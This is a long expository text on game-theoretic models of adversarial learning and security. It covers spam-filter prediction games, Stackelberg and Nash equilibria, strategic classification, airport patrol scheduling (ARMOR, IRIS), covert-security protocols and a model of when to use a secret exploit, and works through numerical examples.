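Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter accounted for one round of a spammer's changes, but not for the spammer's response to the new filter. A prediction game models both sides' choices together. One player, the learner, trains a model such as a spam filter. The other, the data generator, supplies the inputs that the model will classify and can alter them at a cost. Each player has its own loss, so the game can be general-sum.

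### Separate losses for the two sides

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, start with $n$ past emails $x_1,\dots,x_n$, labelled $y_i = +1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The learner picks weights $w$, and the filter blocks an email if its score $w\cdot x$ is positive. The data generator picks altered emails $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$, which represent how future mail will differ from past mail. The learner minimises $J_L$ and the generator minimises $J_G$:

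$$J_L = \sum_i c^L_i\,\ell_L(w\cdot x'_i,\,y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$J_G = \sum_i c^G_i\,\ell_G(w\cdot x'_i,\,y_i) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n}\sum_i \|x'_i - x_i\|^2$$

The weights $c_i$ give the importance of each email to a player, and each player's weights add up to 1. The learner's last term discourages large model weights, which keeps the model simple. The generator's last term is the attack cost, and a higher $\rho_G$ penalizes changes more heavily.

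The generator stands for all senders, honest and dishonest. Any sender loses if the filter blocks the email, so the generator's loss rises with the score $z$ whatever the label. In one version of the game the losses are

$$\ell_L(z,y) = \log(1+e^{-yz}), \qquad \ell_G(z,y) = \log(1+e^{z})$$

For legitimate mail, the filter's and spammer's losses are identical, because both sides want it delivered. For spam, the two sides want opposite outcomes, but the spammer's loss is still not the negative of the filter's. Suppose a spammer has already lowered an email's score to −2, which gets it through. Lowering the score to −4 would raise the filter's loss from 2.13 to 4.02 but reduce the spammer's only from 0.13 to 0.02. That change would be worth at most 1.89 to a zero-sum attacker and at most 0.11 to this spammer. A zero-sum attacker would also benefit from getting legitimate mail blocked, which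 gains a spammer nothing.

### A game with one data point

A smaller game, with squared losses, can be solved by hand. The learner has one input, $x = 1$, with true label 1, and predicts the score $wx$. The data provider wants the score to be 0 and can change $x$ to $x'$. The learner's loss is $(wx'-1)^2$, and the provider minimises

$$(wx')^2 + \gamma\,(x'-1)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x' = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + w^2}$$

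A learner who ignores the provider picks $w = 1$, which fits the original input exactly. If $\gamma = 4$, the provider changes the input to 0.8 and the learner's loss is 0.04. If the learner picks $w = 2$ instead, the provider changes the input to 0.5, the score is 1 and the loss is 0. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, since the loss can't be lower. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because $w = 2$ is the learner's best response to an input of 0.5.

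If the penalty for changes is lower, with $\gamma = 1$, a learner who starts with $w = 1$ and retrains after each response will raise $w$ to 2, then 5, then 26. Each new weight fits the last altered input but makes the provider alter the input further. After the provider responds, the learner's loss is 0.25 at $w = 1$, 0.36 at $w = 2$ and 0.65 at $w = 5$. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. A learner who commits to a weight can allow for the provider's response, knowing that the score will be $w/(1+w^2)$. This score is highest at $w = 1$, so the Stackelberg solution is the naive model, with a loss of 0.25.

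In general, a Nash equilibrium needs $w = 1/x'$, and therefore

$$w^2 - \gamma w + \gamma = 0$$

This equation has no real solution if $\gamma$ is below 4, one if $\gamma = 4$ and two if $\gamma$ is higher. With $\gamma = 4.5$, the equilibria are $w = 1.5$ with an input of 2/3, and $w = 3$ with an input of 1/3. The learner's loss is 0 in both, but the provider's cost is 1.5 in the first and 3 in the second. If the learner plays $w = 3$ and the provider expects $w = 1.5$, the score is 2 and the learner's loss is 1.

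### Conditions for a unique equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues prove that a prediction game has at least one Nash equilibrium if it meets three requirements:

- Both losses are convex and smooth.
- Both penalty terms are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at no less than some minimum rate.
- Each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.

The one-point game has no equilibrium at $\gamma = 1$ because nothing penalises or limits $w$. Capping $w$ at 10 restores one, with $w = 10$ and an input of about 0.01, but the learner's loss there is 0.81, more than three times the Stackelberg loss.

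Uniqueness requires more. The two losses must have the same second derivative at every score, as the two logistic losses above do. The cost of altering one email must not depend on changes to the others, unless both players give each email the same weight. The penalties must also be large enough in combination. For the logistic version it is sufficient that

$$\rho_L\,\rho_G \;\ge\; n\sum_i c^L_i\,c^G_i$$

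The right side is 1 if all emails count equally, so if $\rho_G = 8$, $\rho_L$ has to be at least 1/8. If changes are penalized less, the learner needs a stronger penalty on its own weights.

Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of an earlier uniqueness theorem from *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009). To test the new condition, Brückner and colleagues ran two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. The algorithms always found the same equilibrium when the condition held, and even when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value. With much weaker penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The learner and the generator may then aim for different equilibria, as in the game with $\gamma = 4.5$, and either can do arbitrarily badly.

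Even a unique equilibrium is a good guide only if both sides know each other's cost functions, choose rationally and move without seeing the other's choice. A spammer who sends test messages to the filter violates the last condition, and Lowd and Meek's results suggest that such testing can require few messages.

### The Stackelberg version

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the learner commit first. The learner then solves

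$$\min_w \;\max_{x' \in R(w)} J_L(w,x') \qquad \text{where} \qquad R(w) = \arg\min_{x'} J_G(w,x')$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The maximum matters only if the generator has several equally good responses. The learner then prepares for the most harmful one, unlike the defenders in earlier examples. The learner no longer needs a unique Nash equilibrium or a generator who doesn't know the model, but it still needs the generator to minimise the assumed cost.

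Bilevel problems are NP-hard even if every part is linear, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer simplify the problem by letting the generator change an email's features freely, at a cost that depends only on distance. The best response then moves each email directly against the filter's weights:

$$x'_i = x_i - t_i\,w$$

where $t_i$ is larger the more the sender still gains from a lower score. Substituting this into the learner's problem leaves a single minimisation. Standard software can find a local solution, though there may be a better one elsewhere.

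If the generator's loss is the score and all emails count equally, every $t_i$ is $1/\rho_G$ and every score falls by $\|w\|^2/\rho_G$. The Stackelberg filter is then a version of an existing classifier, the support vector machine (SVM) with uneven margins. It leaves more room between the threshold and the spam than between the threshold and the legitimate mail, to allow for this drop in scores.

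### Tests on later email

Both papers tested their filters on the same four collections, which hold about 480,000 emails sent between 1999 and 2010. The researchers trained each filter 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part of a collection, then tested it on later mail, divided into 20 successive periods. They scored filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that is blocked. This gave 80 comparisons between each pair of filters, and a filter won a comparison if its score was significantly higher.

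The table's minimax filter for 2011 is the Stackelberg filter with the generator's loss replaced by the negative of the learner's loss. The one for 2012 is an SVM trained to withstand the removal of up to 25 words from each spam email.

| Test | Filter | Wins–losses against an ordinary SVM | Wins–losses against the minimax filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Minimax | 50–8 | – |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, linear loss | 54–6 | 46–17 |
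| 2011 | Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69–6 | 48–9 |
| 2011 | Nash, logistic loss | 72–0 | 57–2 |
| 2012 | Minimax | 20–30 | – |
| 2012 | Nash, logistic loss | 57–8 | 57–5 |
| 2012 | Nash SVM | 65–2 | 57–3 |

The equilibrium filters clearly beat the minimax filters in both years. Minimax training beat ordinary training in some cases but not others, depending on the version and how the researchers tuned it. Nash and Stackelberg filters were about equally good. The logistic Stackelberg filter won 16 comparisons against the Nash filter and lost 14, so these data don't show which side is better modeled as moving first.

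The minimax filters may have performed worse because they were trained against the wrong changes. In the 2012 test on mail from an email service provider, the minimax attacker removed 24.8 words from the average spam email, almost the maximum, and could not add any. In the logistic Nash equilibrium, the sender removed 31.2 words and added 22.5. That sender could also alter legitimate mail but changed fewer than two words per email, because the filter already classified most of it as the sender wanted.

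These results don't establish that spammers were responding to filters, because any gradual change in email would favour a filter trained to expect change. On the collection that covered only three months, the game-theoretic filters had little advantage. Their advantage also shrank as the training sets grew, and Brückner and colleagues report that these filters took up to 150 times as long to train as the ordinary methods.

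### Exact solutions for squared losses

The one-point game belongs to a class of Stackelberg prediction games that can be solved exactly, although bilevel problems are hard in general. The learner fits a linear predictor with squared loss. The data provider has a preferred score for each input and incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared distance it moves that input. In 2020 Bishop and colleagues found the best solution by solving a series of semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation problem that takes a lot of computation. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) needed only one such program, where the older method typically needed about 30. They then reduced that program to a simpler type of problem, and report speeds up to 20,000 times those of the older method.

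Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, start from a 2022 result that turns the game into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere. For the one-point game, the sphere is a circle of radius 1. If $s$ is a point's horizontal coordinate, the learner minimises

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{2}\,s - 1\right)^2, \qquad -1 \le s \le 1$$

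The best point is $s = 1$ for both values of $\gamma$ in the example. It gives a loss of 0 at $\gamma = 4$ and 0.25 at $\gamma = 1$, as before.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm alternates between solving a set of linear equations and moving the result to the nearest point on the sphere. The equations' coefficients never change, so the algorithm does most of the computation only once. This makes it fast when there are many features and most of their values are zero.

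They argue that every point where the algorithm settles is the best solution, because it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. But in the one-point game with $\gamma = 1$, those conditions also hold at $s = -1$, where the loss is 2.25, the highest on the circle. An algorithm that keeps reducing the loss is unlikely to stop there, but the guarantee needs a further argument.

All these methods take the provider's preferred scores and $\gamma$ as given. Faster computation doesn't help a learner who has the wrong values.

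### Randomised prediction games

In the games so far, the learner picks one model and the attacker picks one set of altered inputs. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets each player pick a probability distribution instead. The learner draws its weights from a bell curve whose mean and spread it chooses, and the attacker does the same for each altered input. Each player minimises its expected cost. As with the guard who tosses a coin, randomising helps the learner only if the attacker can't see the outcome.

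Randomising doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that one exists if each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and each player's expected cost is continuous and quasi-convex in that player's own choices. Quasi-convexity means that once the cost starts to rise along a straight line through those choices, it can't fall again further along. The SVM game in their paper meets these conditions but may have several equilibria.

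They could have guaranteed a unique equilibrium by raising the penalties, but decided against it. A higher penalty on the attacker limits the changes that the learner trains against, and a higher penalty on the learner prevents it from fitting legitimate inputs closely. Either can leave a looser boundary around the legitimate inputs, which an attacker can get inside more easily. They think the unique equilibrium of the game with higher penalties may protect the learner less than one of several equilibria of the original game.

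### People who want a better decision

The data generator may have no quarrel with the learner at all. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, models people who change their features at a cost to get a better decision. If the rule $f$ gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, a person with features $x$ picks the $x'$ that maximises

$$f(x') - c(x,x')$$

The learner publishes its decision rule first and wants its decisions to match what each person deserved before changing their data. This is a Stackelberg game, but the learner and a qualified applicant want the same decision.

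Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 50. Applicants can inflate their scores, but each point costs them a tenth of what approval is worth, so nobody will add more than 10. If the lender sets the threshold at 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets a loan. If it sets the threshold at 60, only qualified applicants find it worthwhile to reach it, and the lender makes no mistakes. But qualified applicants with true scores below 60 then have to inflate them, which costs someone with a true score of 55 half of what approval is worth.

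A minimax lender would instead assume that applicants move up to 10 points in whichever direction causes a mistake. Unqualified people would raise their scores, and qualified people would lower theirs to get themselves refused. Then any threshold from 40 to 60 leads to wrong decisions across a 20-point range of true scores, so the lender has no reason to prefer 60, the threshold that works perfectly against applicants who want loans.

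The higher threshold is better only if applicants change their scores in response. If they don't know the rule or can't change their scores, a threshold of 60 wrongly refuses everyone who scores between 50 and 60, while a threshold of 50 makes no mistakes.

### When the equilibrium learner is fragile

The one-point game shows the same trade-off. Suppose a minimax learner assumes only that the provider can change the input to any value between 0.5 and 1.5 and wants to maximize the loss. The learner's best choice is $w = 1$, which limits the loss to 0.25. This is also the naive choice, because the range is symmetric around 1. The table compares this learner with one who assumes $\gamma = 4$ and plays the equilibrium weight, $w = 2$.

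| What the provider does | Loss at $w = 1$ | Loss at $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with $\gamma = 4$, as assumed | 0.04 | 0 |
| Best response with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Best response with $\gamma = 16$ | 0.003 | 0.36 |
| Leaves the input alone | 0 | 1 |
| Worst change between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

The minimax learner gives up 0.04 if the assumed model of the provider is right. The equilibrium learner loses far more if the provider does nothing, because it has corrected for a change that did not happen. If the provider either responds as expected or does nothing, $w = 2$ is better only if the provider responds as expected more than 96 per cent of the time. Even against a provider who always best-responds, $w = 2$ is better only if $\gamma$ is between 2 and about 5.5.

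Results on real email are less extreme. Brückner and colleagues simulated senders who either changed nothing or played the Nash equilibrium, and compared the Nash filter with ordinary logistic regression. On the service provider's mail, the Nash filter's F-measure was 0.033 lower if senders changed nothing and 0.013 higher if they played the equilibrium. The Nash filter therefore has the higher average F-measure only if senders play the equilibrium more than about 72 per cent of the time. On a collection from mailing lists, the loss was 0.003 and the gain 0.018, so the threshold is about 14 per cent.

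An attacker may also do more damage than the equilibrium predicts. Rota Bulò and colleagues tested classifiers against a white-box attacker who made the most harmful change within a distance limit. The classifiers had to tell apart two handwritten digits, one of which was treated as malicious. On 6 and 7, the Nash SVM held up better than an ordinary SVM but worse than a minimax SVM. The randomised classifier did about as well as the minimax SVM on those digits, and about as well as the Nash SVM on 1 and 3.

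A learner could reduce these risks by estimating the generator's costs from data, but Brückner and colleagues found this difficult. They set aside the newest part of their training mail to tune the filters, hoping to see how senders were changing. Varying $\rho_G$ hardly changed the results on that mail but changed them much more on later mail, which a learner would not yet have when choosing $\rho_G$.

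## Security games: placing limited guards against an attacker with different goals

A prediction game may have no equilibrium, or several that conflict, and the learner's best choice can depend on who moves first. Security games avoid most of these problems, even when the two sides have different goals. They model a defender, such as an airport police force, with too few guards to protect every place an attacker might target.

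In Korzhyk and colleagues' definition, the attacker picks one of $n$ targets and the defender decides where to put a fixed number of guards. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one for an attack on it while a guard covers it and one for an attack while it is uncovered. Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker:

$$u_D^{\text{cov}}(i) > u_D^{\text{unc}}(i), \qquad u_A^{\text{cov}}(i) < u_A^{\text{unc}}(i)$$

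The sizes of these two effects need not be related. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there, so the defender's strategy can be described by the coverage probability $x_i$, the chance that target $i$ is guarded. With 10 guards and 100 targets, the defender chooses 100 probabilities instead of a distribution over about 17 trillion possible placements.

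An attack cost lowers the attacker's payoff from a target whether or not the target is guarded, so less coverage is enough to deter an attack there, as in the inspection game. The analyst adds a dummy target to represent the attacker's option not to attack.

The bank's game is not a security game, because watching the transfers that the thief raids lowers the bank's payoff. The inspection game also differs, because its defender pays for each check, while the guards in a security game are already employed.

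### Checkpoints, dogs and air marshals

Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles airport have used a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and to send bomb-sniffing dogs around its eight terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights, began limited use of a related program, IRIS, in October 2009. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes both. The programs solve a Stackelberg game, on the assumption that terrorists study security before they attack. They calculate how often to cover each target, then draw a schedule at random with those probabilities.

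Security experts supply the payoffs. For a road into the airport, these depend on how likely a checkpoint is to intercept an attacker, how much damage an attacker using that road could do, and what kind of attacker the police face. The experts also use intelligence to estimate the attacker's payoffs. The game isn't necessarily zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain publicity.

The air marshals' problem is much larger. One test region had 2,571 flights in a week, so specifying four payoffs for each would have required entering 10,284 numbers. IRIS instead calculates the payoffs from attributes of the flights, which took 114 entries.

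Some deployed systems do use a zero-sum model. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, gives the example of metro patrols that look for fare evaders. Fines and unpaid fares transfer money between the evader and the metro, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But ease of calculation is a poor reason to assume opposed goals, because Xu proves that, for any given set of possible guard placements, an efficient method for zero-sum games yields efficient methods for finding Stackelberg and Nash equilibria when the goals differ.

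### One guard and three targets

Korzhyk and colleagues' three-target example, described earlier, shows how much the choice of model matters. The attacker gets 1 for hitting an uncovered target and 0 for hitting a covered one. The defender has one guard and gets 1, 2 or 3 for a capture, depending on the target, so the expected payoff is $x_1$, $2x_2$ or $3x_3$.

The maximin strategy makes these three payoffs equal:

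$$x_1 = 2x_2 = 3x_3, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$$

The solution guarantees the defender 6/11. The minimax strategy, which covers all three targets equally, guarantees only 1/3 but holds the attacker to 2/3.

A defender who can commit openly should cover the third target slightly less than the other two, so that the attacker prefers it. A capture there is worth the most to the defender.

| Coverage | Defender's payoff, first target | Second target | Third target | Attacker's choice |
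|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 (maximin) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Third |
| 0.33 each (minimax) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Indifferent |
| 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 (commitment) | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 | Third |

The commitment raises the defender's payoff from 0.55 to 0.96 if the attacker responds as expected. It is better than the maximin strategy as long as the chance of an attack on the third target is above about one in three, even if all other attacks hit the first. But the attacker prefers the third target by only 0.68 to 0.66, so the outcome is as sensitive to small errors as in the bank's game.

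### Nash strategies and the attacker's payoffs

Korzhyk and colleagues' central theorem covers security games in which neither side moves first. In these games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, which make the attacker's best achievable payoff as small as possible. The defender can therefore find them by solving a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoffs are the attacker's with the signs reversed.

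Using the defender's own losses instead gives the maximin strategy. This strategy is not part of any Nash equilibrium in the three-target game, because the attacker would always choose the third target and the defender would then want to keep the guard there.

The proof compares the real game with a zero-sum version built from the attacker's payoffs. Let $y_i$ be the probability of an attack on target $i$. Let $\Delta_D(i)$ be what the defender gains when a guard covers the attacked target, and $\Delta_A(i)$ what the attacker loses. Extra coverage of target $i$ is worth $y_i\,\Delta_D(i)$ to the defender in the real game and $\bar y_i\,\Delta_A(i)$ in the zero-sum version, where $\bar y_i$ is the probability of an attack there. Now set

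$$\bar y_i \;\propto\; y_i\,\frac{\Delta_D(i)}{\Delta_A(i)}$$

The defender then ranks every coverage the same way in both games. The attacker is indifferent between the two sets of attack probabilities, because both use the same targets, which all give the attacker the same expected payoff. Each equilibrium of one game therefore corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same coverage. In the zero-sum version, the defender's Nash strategies are the minimax strategies, so the same is true in the real game.

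In the three-target game, the zero-sum attacker attacks each target with probability 1/3. The real attacker attacks them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, most often choosing the target where a capture is worth least to the defender. This game fails the test for strategically zero-sum games, which allows only one pair of weights for the whole game. The argument still holds because the proof rescales each target separately.

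The guard earns 6/11 at any of the three targets when the attacker plays the equilibrium probabilities. Equal coverage therefore earns 6/11 on average, the same amount the maximin strategy guarantees against every attacker. So the theorem doesn't show that the Nash strategy earns more than the maximin strategy. Without commitment, this defender gains nothing from knowing the attacker's real payoffs, as in the inspection game. Korzhyk and colleagues ask whether a strategy designed for commitment is still a best response if the attacker isn't watching. They do not argue that a defender should play a Nash strategy in simultaneous play.

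In a security game, the defender avoids the problem of choosing between equilibria. Any Nash strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the attacker, so the two sides can't fail to reach an equilibrium by choosing strategies from different ones, as the learner and the data provider could. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, though the defender's may vary.

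If the guards are identical and each can cover any one target, the minimax coverage usually has a simple formula. Let $E$ be the attacker's best achievable payoff. Then

$$x_i = \frac{u_A^{\text{unc}}(i) - E}{u_A^{\text{unc}}(i) - u_A^{\text{cov}}(i)}$$

for every target that would give the attacker more than $E$ if uncovered, and $x_i = 0$ for the rest. The defender finds $E$ by lowering it until the coverage uses up all the guards.

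Suppose three terminals are worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker if uncovered and nothing if covered, and the defender has one guard. The formula gives coverage of 62.5, 37.5 and 0 per cent, with $E = 3.75$. The third terminal gets no guard, however much the defender values it, because the attacker can earn 3.75 elsewhere and only 2 there. A maximin defender who valued that terminal highly would guard it. Leaving it unguarded is safe only if the defender has estimated the attacker's payoffs correctly.

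### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has studied the guards. This uncertainty is harmless if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is then also a Nash strategy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimax payoff. The defender could switch to a minimax strategy and then remove a little coverage from the targets that had attracted the attacker. Those targets would remain the most attractive but have more coverage than before, so the defender would do better, which contradicts the assumption that the original commitment was best.

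In the three-target game, the defender's best commitment is equal coverage if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. This is also the defender's Nash strategy, but the defender gets 1 with commitment and 6/11 without it because the attacker's choice of target differs.

Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who knows only the probability that the attacker can observe the strategy. A strategy that is both Stackelberg and Nash remains an equilibrium strategy for any value of that probability. The airport problem meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time.

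### Tours that tie targets together

Air marshals fly complete tours, so they can't always cover one flight without covering another. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the problems this can cause with an example in which a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: covered / uncovered | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
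| Attacker: covered / uncovered | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

In simultaneous play, the attacker never chooses target 3 or 4, so the guard always covers the first pair. The attacker hits target 2 and the defender gets −2. A defender who commits in advance covers each pair half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by hitting target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The guard spends half its time at targets that nobody will attack because that is the only way to make target 1 attractive enough.

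If the guard could cover target 2 alone, the defender could cover target 2 all the time and target 1 two-thirds of the time. This would raise the defender's payoff to 9.67, and the strategy would also be a Nash strategy.

A strategy can be a good gamble even if it isn't a Nash strategy. If the attacker isn't watching and attacks target 2 anyway, splitting the guard's time gives the defender −2.5 instead of −2. Committing to this split is worthwhile if the chance that the attacker is watching and responds as expected is more than about 1 in 24.

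To test how often the two strategies differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each combination of settings. When each guard had to cover a tour of two or three targets and the attacker could hit only one target, fewer than 6 per cent of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy. That share fell to zero as the number of available tours increased. This is encouraging for the air marshals, who have many possible tours, most of them covering only two flights. But the payoffs were random integers between −10 and 10, and real payoffs may follow patterns that make such differences more or less common.

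### Several attacks at once

The two strategies differ much more often if the attacker can hit two or three targets at once. In the random games, they differed across a wide range of settings, even when each guard covered a single target.

In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of three targets. If the first target is hit unguarded, the defender loses 11 and the attacker gains 3. If it is hit while guarded, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 1. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 and the attacker gains 2 if it is hit unguarded, and neither gains or loses anything if it is guarded.

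A committed defender covers the first target two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-sixth of the time. Each target is then worth 5/3 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, it hits the second and third, and the defender loses 5.

Without commitment, the defender can't influence where the attacks fall, and guarding the first target is worthwhile only as a deterrent. The guard saves only 1 there but 3 at either of the others, and at least one of those has a one-half or greater chance of being attacked. The defender therefore leaves the first target uncovered and splits the guard's time between the other two. The attacker always hits the first target and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

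The theorem fails here because the probability of attacking a target cannot exceed 1. With one attack, the equilibrium puts probability 0.6 on the first target, so two attacks would require a probability of 1.2. When every doubled probability is at most 1, as with three identical targets, the defender's Nash strategy for one attack still works for two.

### Evidence from deployment

Nobody has measured whether ARMOR or IRIS prevents attacks. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that this would require knowing how many attacks the security kept from happening. Jain and colleagues decided against a long trial that alternated old and new schedules, because everything else that affects security would have had to stay constant and attackers would have been responding to a mixture of the two systems.

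Police at the Los Angeles checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, when they used it all year. But they had previously staffed a single checkpoint a day, and a larger budget later allowed several, which could explain much of the increase. The experts had also estimated payoffs for other attackers, not for drivers carrying drugs.

Simulations give a more precise comparison, but they assume that the attacker has the payoffs in the model and best-responds to the schedule. With the payoffs estimated for the airport, three dog teams scheduled by the program earned the defender an average of 1.11, while six teams placed uniformly at random earned −1.47. In similar tests with air marshals and invented payoffs, uniform random schedules achieved 81 per cent of the program's result in the largest region.

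Some of the practical benefit may come simply from making the police checkpoint harder to predict. Before ARMOR, the police moved it in a fixed sequence that eventually repeated, so anyone who watched long enough could have worked out where it would be. A program with no model of the attacker's goals could have fixed this predictability.

Taylor and colleagues also checked how far the schedules depended on the payoffs. Quadrupling the defender's loss from a successful attack didn't change the strategy for one or three checkpoints, and changed it only slightly for two. This may be because, as Korzhyk and colleagues found, the defender's best commitment normally depends only on the attacker's payoffs when each guard covers one place and there is one kind of attacker. ARMOR allows for several kinds of attacker, so their result doesn't apply to it exactly. The test is little help in judging the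 effect of errors in the attacker's payoffs, which matter more.

In laboratory experiments, people tried to take gold that pirates were guarding and were paid according to how well they did. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition, whether the players could see the defender's strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. The players were not terrorists, but the experiments tested the schedules without assuming that attackers calculate perfectly.

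There is less public evidence about IRIS. The air marshal service told the developers that the program had met its requirements in an internal evaluation, but disclosed no details. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), a report from the US government's audit office, notes that outside reviewers had already asked the service to choose flights less predictably. A later audit, GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), found that the service considered its travel budget and staff numbers, but not risk, when it first divided its resources between domestic and international flights. A scheduling program that only assigns the marshals it is given can't correct a poor division between the two.

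## The price of being detected

In a security game, an attacker who runs into a guard gets a lower payoff, whose value an expert supplies. That value includes the detection cost. A detected attacker may go to prison, lose an account or access to a system that took months to enter, or find that the defender has patched the hole an exploit relied on. A threat model that describes the attacker only by a budget leaves out some of these losses and undercounts others.

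| Loss | Must the defender identify the attacker? | What an attack budget can include |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment or loss of reputation | Yes | Nothing |
| Closed account | No | The price of a new account |
| Patched hole | No | The price of a new exploit, but not the lost chance to use the old one later |
| Lost access to a system | No | The cost of breaking in again |

A budget is a fixed sum, whereas the expected loss from being detected depends on how likely the defender is to notice. If a noisy attack and a quiet one each cost $900, an attacker with a $1,000 budget and no other costs has no reason to prefer the quiet one.

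### Covert security

Protocols for joint calculations on private data have traditionally assumed one of two kinds of dishonest party. Semi-honest parties follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Malicious parties may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) added a third kind, a party who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught, such as a company that bad publicity would seriously harm.

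Their definition sets a deterrence factor $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Leaving aside negligible errors, the protocol must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{honest parties identify the cheater}] \;\ge\; \varepsilon \cdot \Pr[\text{cheating succeeds}]$$

The right side is a product because someone who cheats in one run out of a hundred can't get caught in half of all runs. The protocol must also almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a real cheater could blame a malfunction.

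Aumann and Lindell built on a two-party protocol by Yao, in which one party, the builder, encrypts a circuit that performs the calculation and the other party runs it. A dishonest builder could send a circuit that calculates something else. In Aumann and Lindell's version, the builder sends two circuits and the other party picks one at random to open and inspect, so it catches a single false circuit half the time. If the builder sends ten circuits and the other party opens all but one, the detection probability $\varepsilon$ rises to 9/10.

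In the weakest of their three versions of covert security, achieving a deterrence factor of one half takes twice the computation and communication of Yao's semi-honest protocol. The strongest version takes more, but it was still much more efficient than any protocol then known for malicious parties. Those protocols have since become much faster, so the saving is probably smaller today. For groups with an honest majority, Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009), in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, caught cheating with probability 1/4 using roughly twice the resources of a semi-honest protocol.

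Whether this is enough to deter cheating depends on what cheaters lose and keep when they are caught. Suppose the other party's data are worth $G$ to the cheater and the penalty is $F$. In the strongest version, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing, so $\varepsilon$ has to be above $G/(G+F)$, which is the inspection game's threshold without the attack cost. In the other two versions, the cheater may already have the data when caught, so $\varepsilon$ has to be above $G/F$.

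With $G = 100$ and $F = 60$, the strongest version needs $\varepsilon$ above 0.625, and three circuits are enough to achieve this. In the other versions no deterrence factor is high enough, because even a cheater who is always caught gains data worth 100 and loses only 60. The weakest version also lets the cheater decide whether to cheat based on the other party's data, and so wait for a run in which $G$ is unusually high.

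The detection guarantee covers any attacker with limited computing power, including one who doesn't mind getting caught. But the conclusion that nobody will cheat holds only if the cheater has an identity worth protecting and expects a penalty that outweighs the gain. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original model, the victim can't prove the cheating to anyone else. A company caught cheating could deny it and might lose only one business partner. Asharov and Orlandi dealt with this in 2012 by letting the victim produce a proof that any outsider can check.

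### When to use a secret exploit

A government that holds a secret exploit risks losing it each time it is used. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the decision with two probabilities. Stealth, $S$, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner leaves it unused. Each year brings a situation with stakes $s$, and the owner uses the exploit if the stakes reach a threshold $T$. The exploit is then worth

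$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{(1 - wP) + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w\,(P - S)}$$

where $G(T)$ is the average gain when the owner uses it and $w$ is the value today of a dollar next year.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with $P = 0.9$, $S = 0.45$ and $w = 0.9$. An owner who uses the exploit every year gains 3.5 on average, so $V = 3.5/0.595 = 5.88$. An owner who waits for stakes of at least 3 uses it in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 each time on average, so $V = 3/0.46 = 6.52$.

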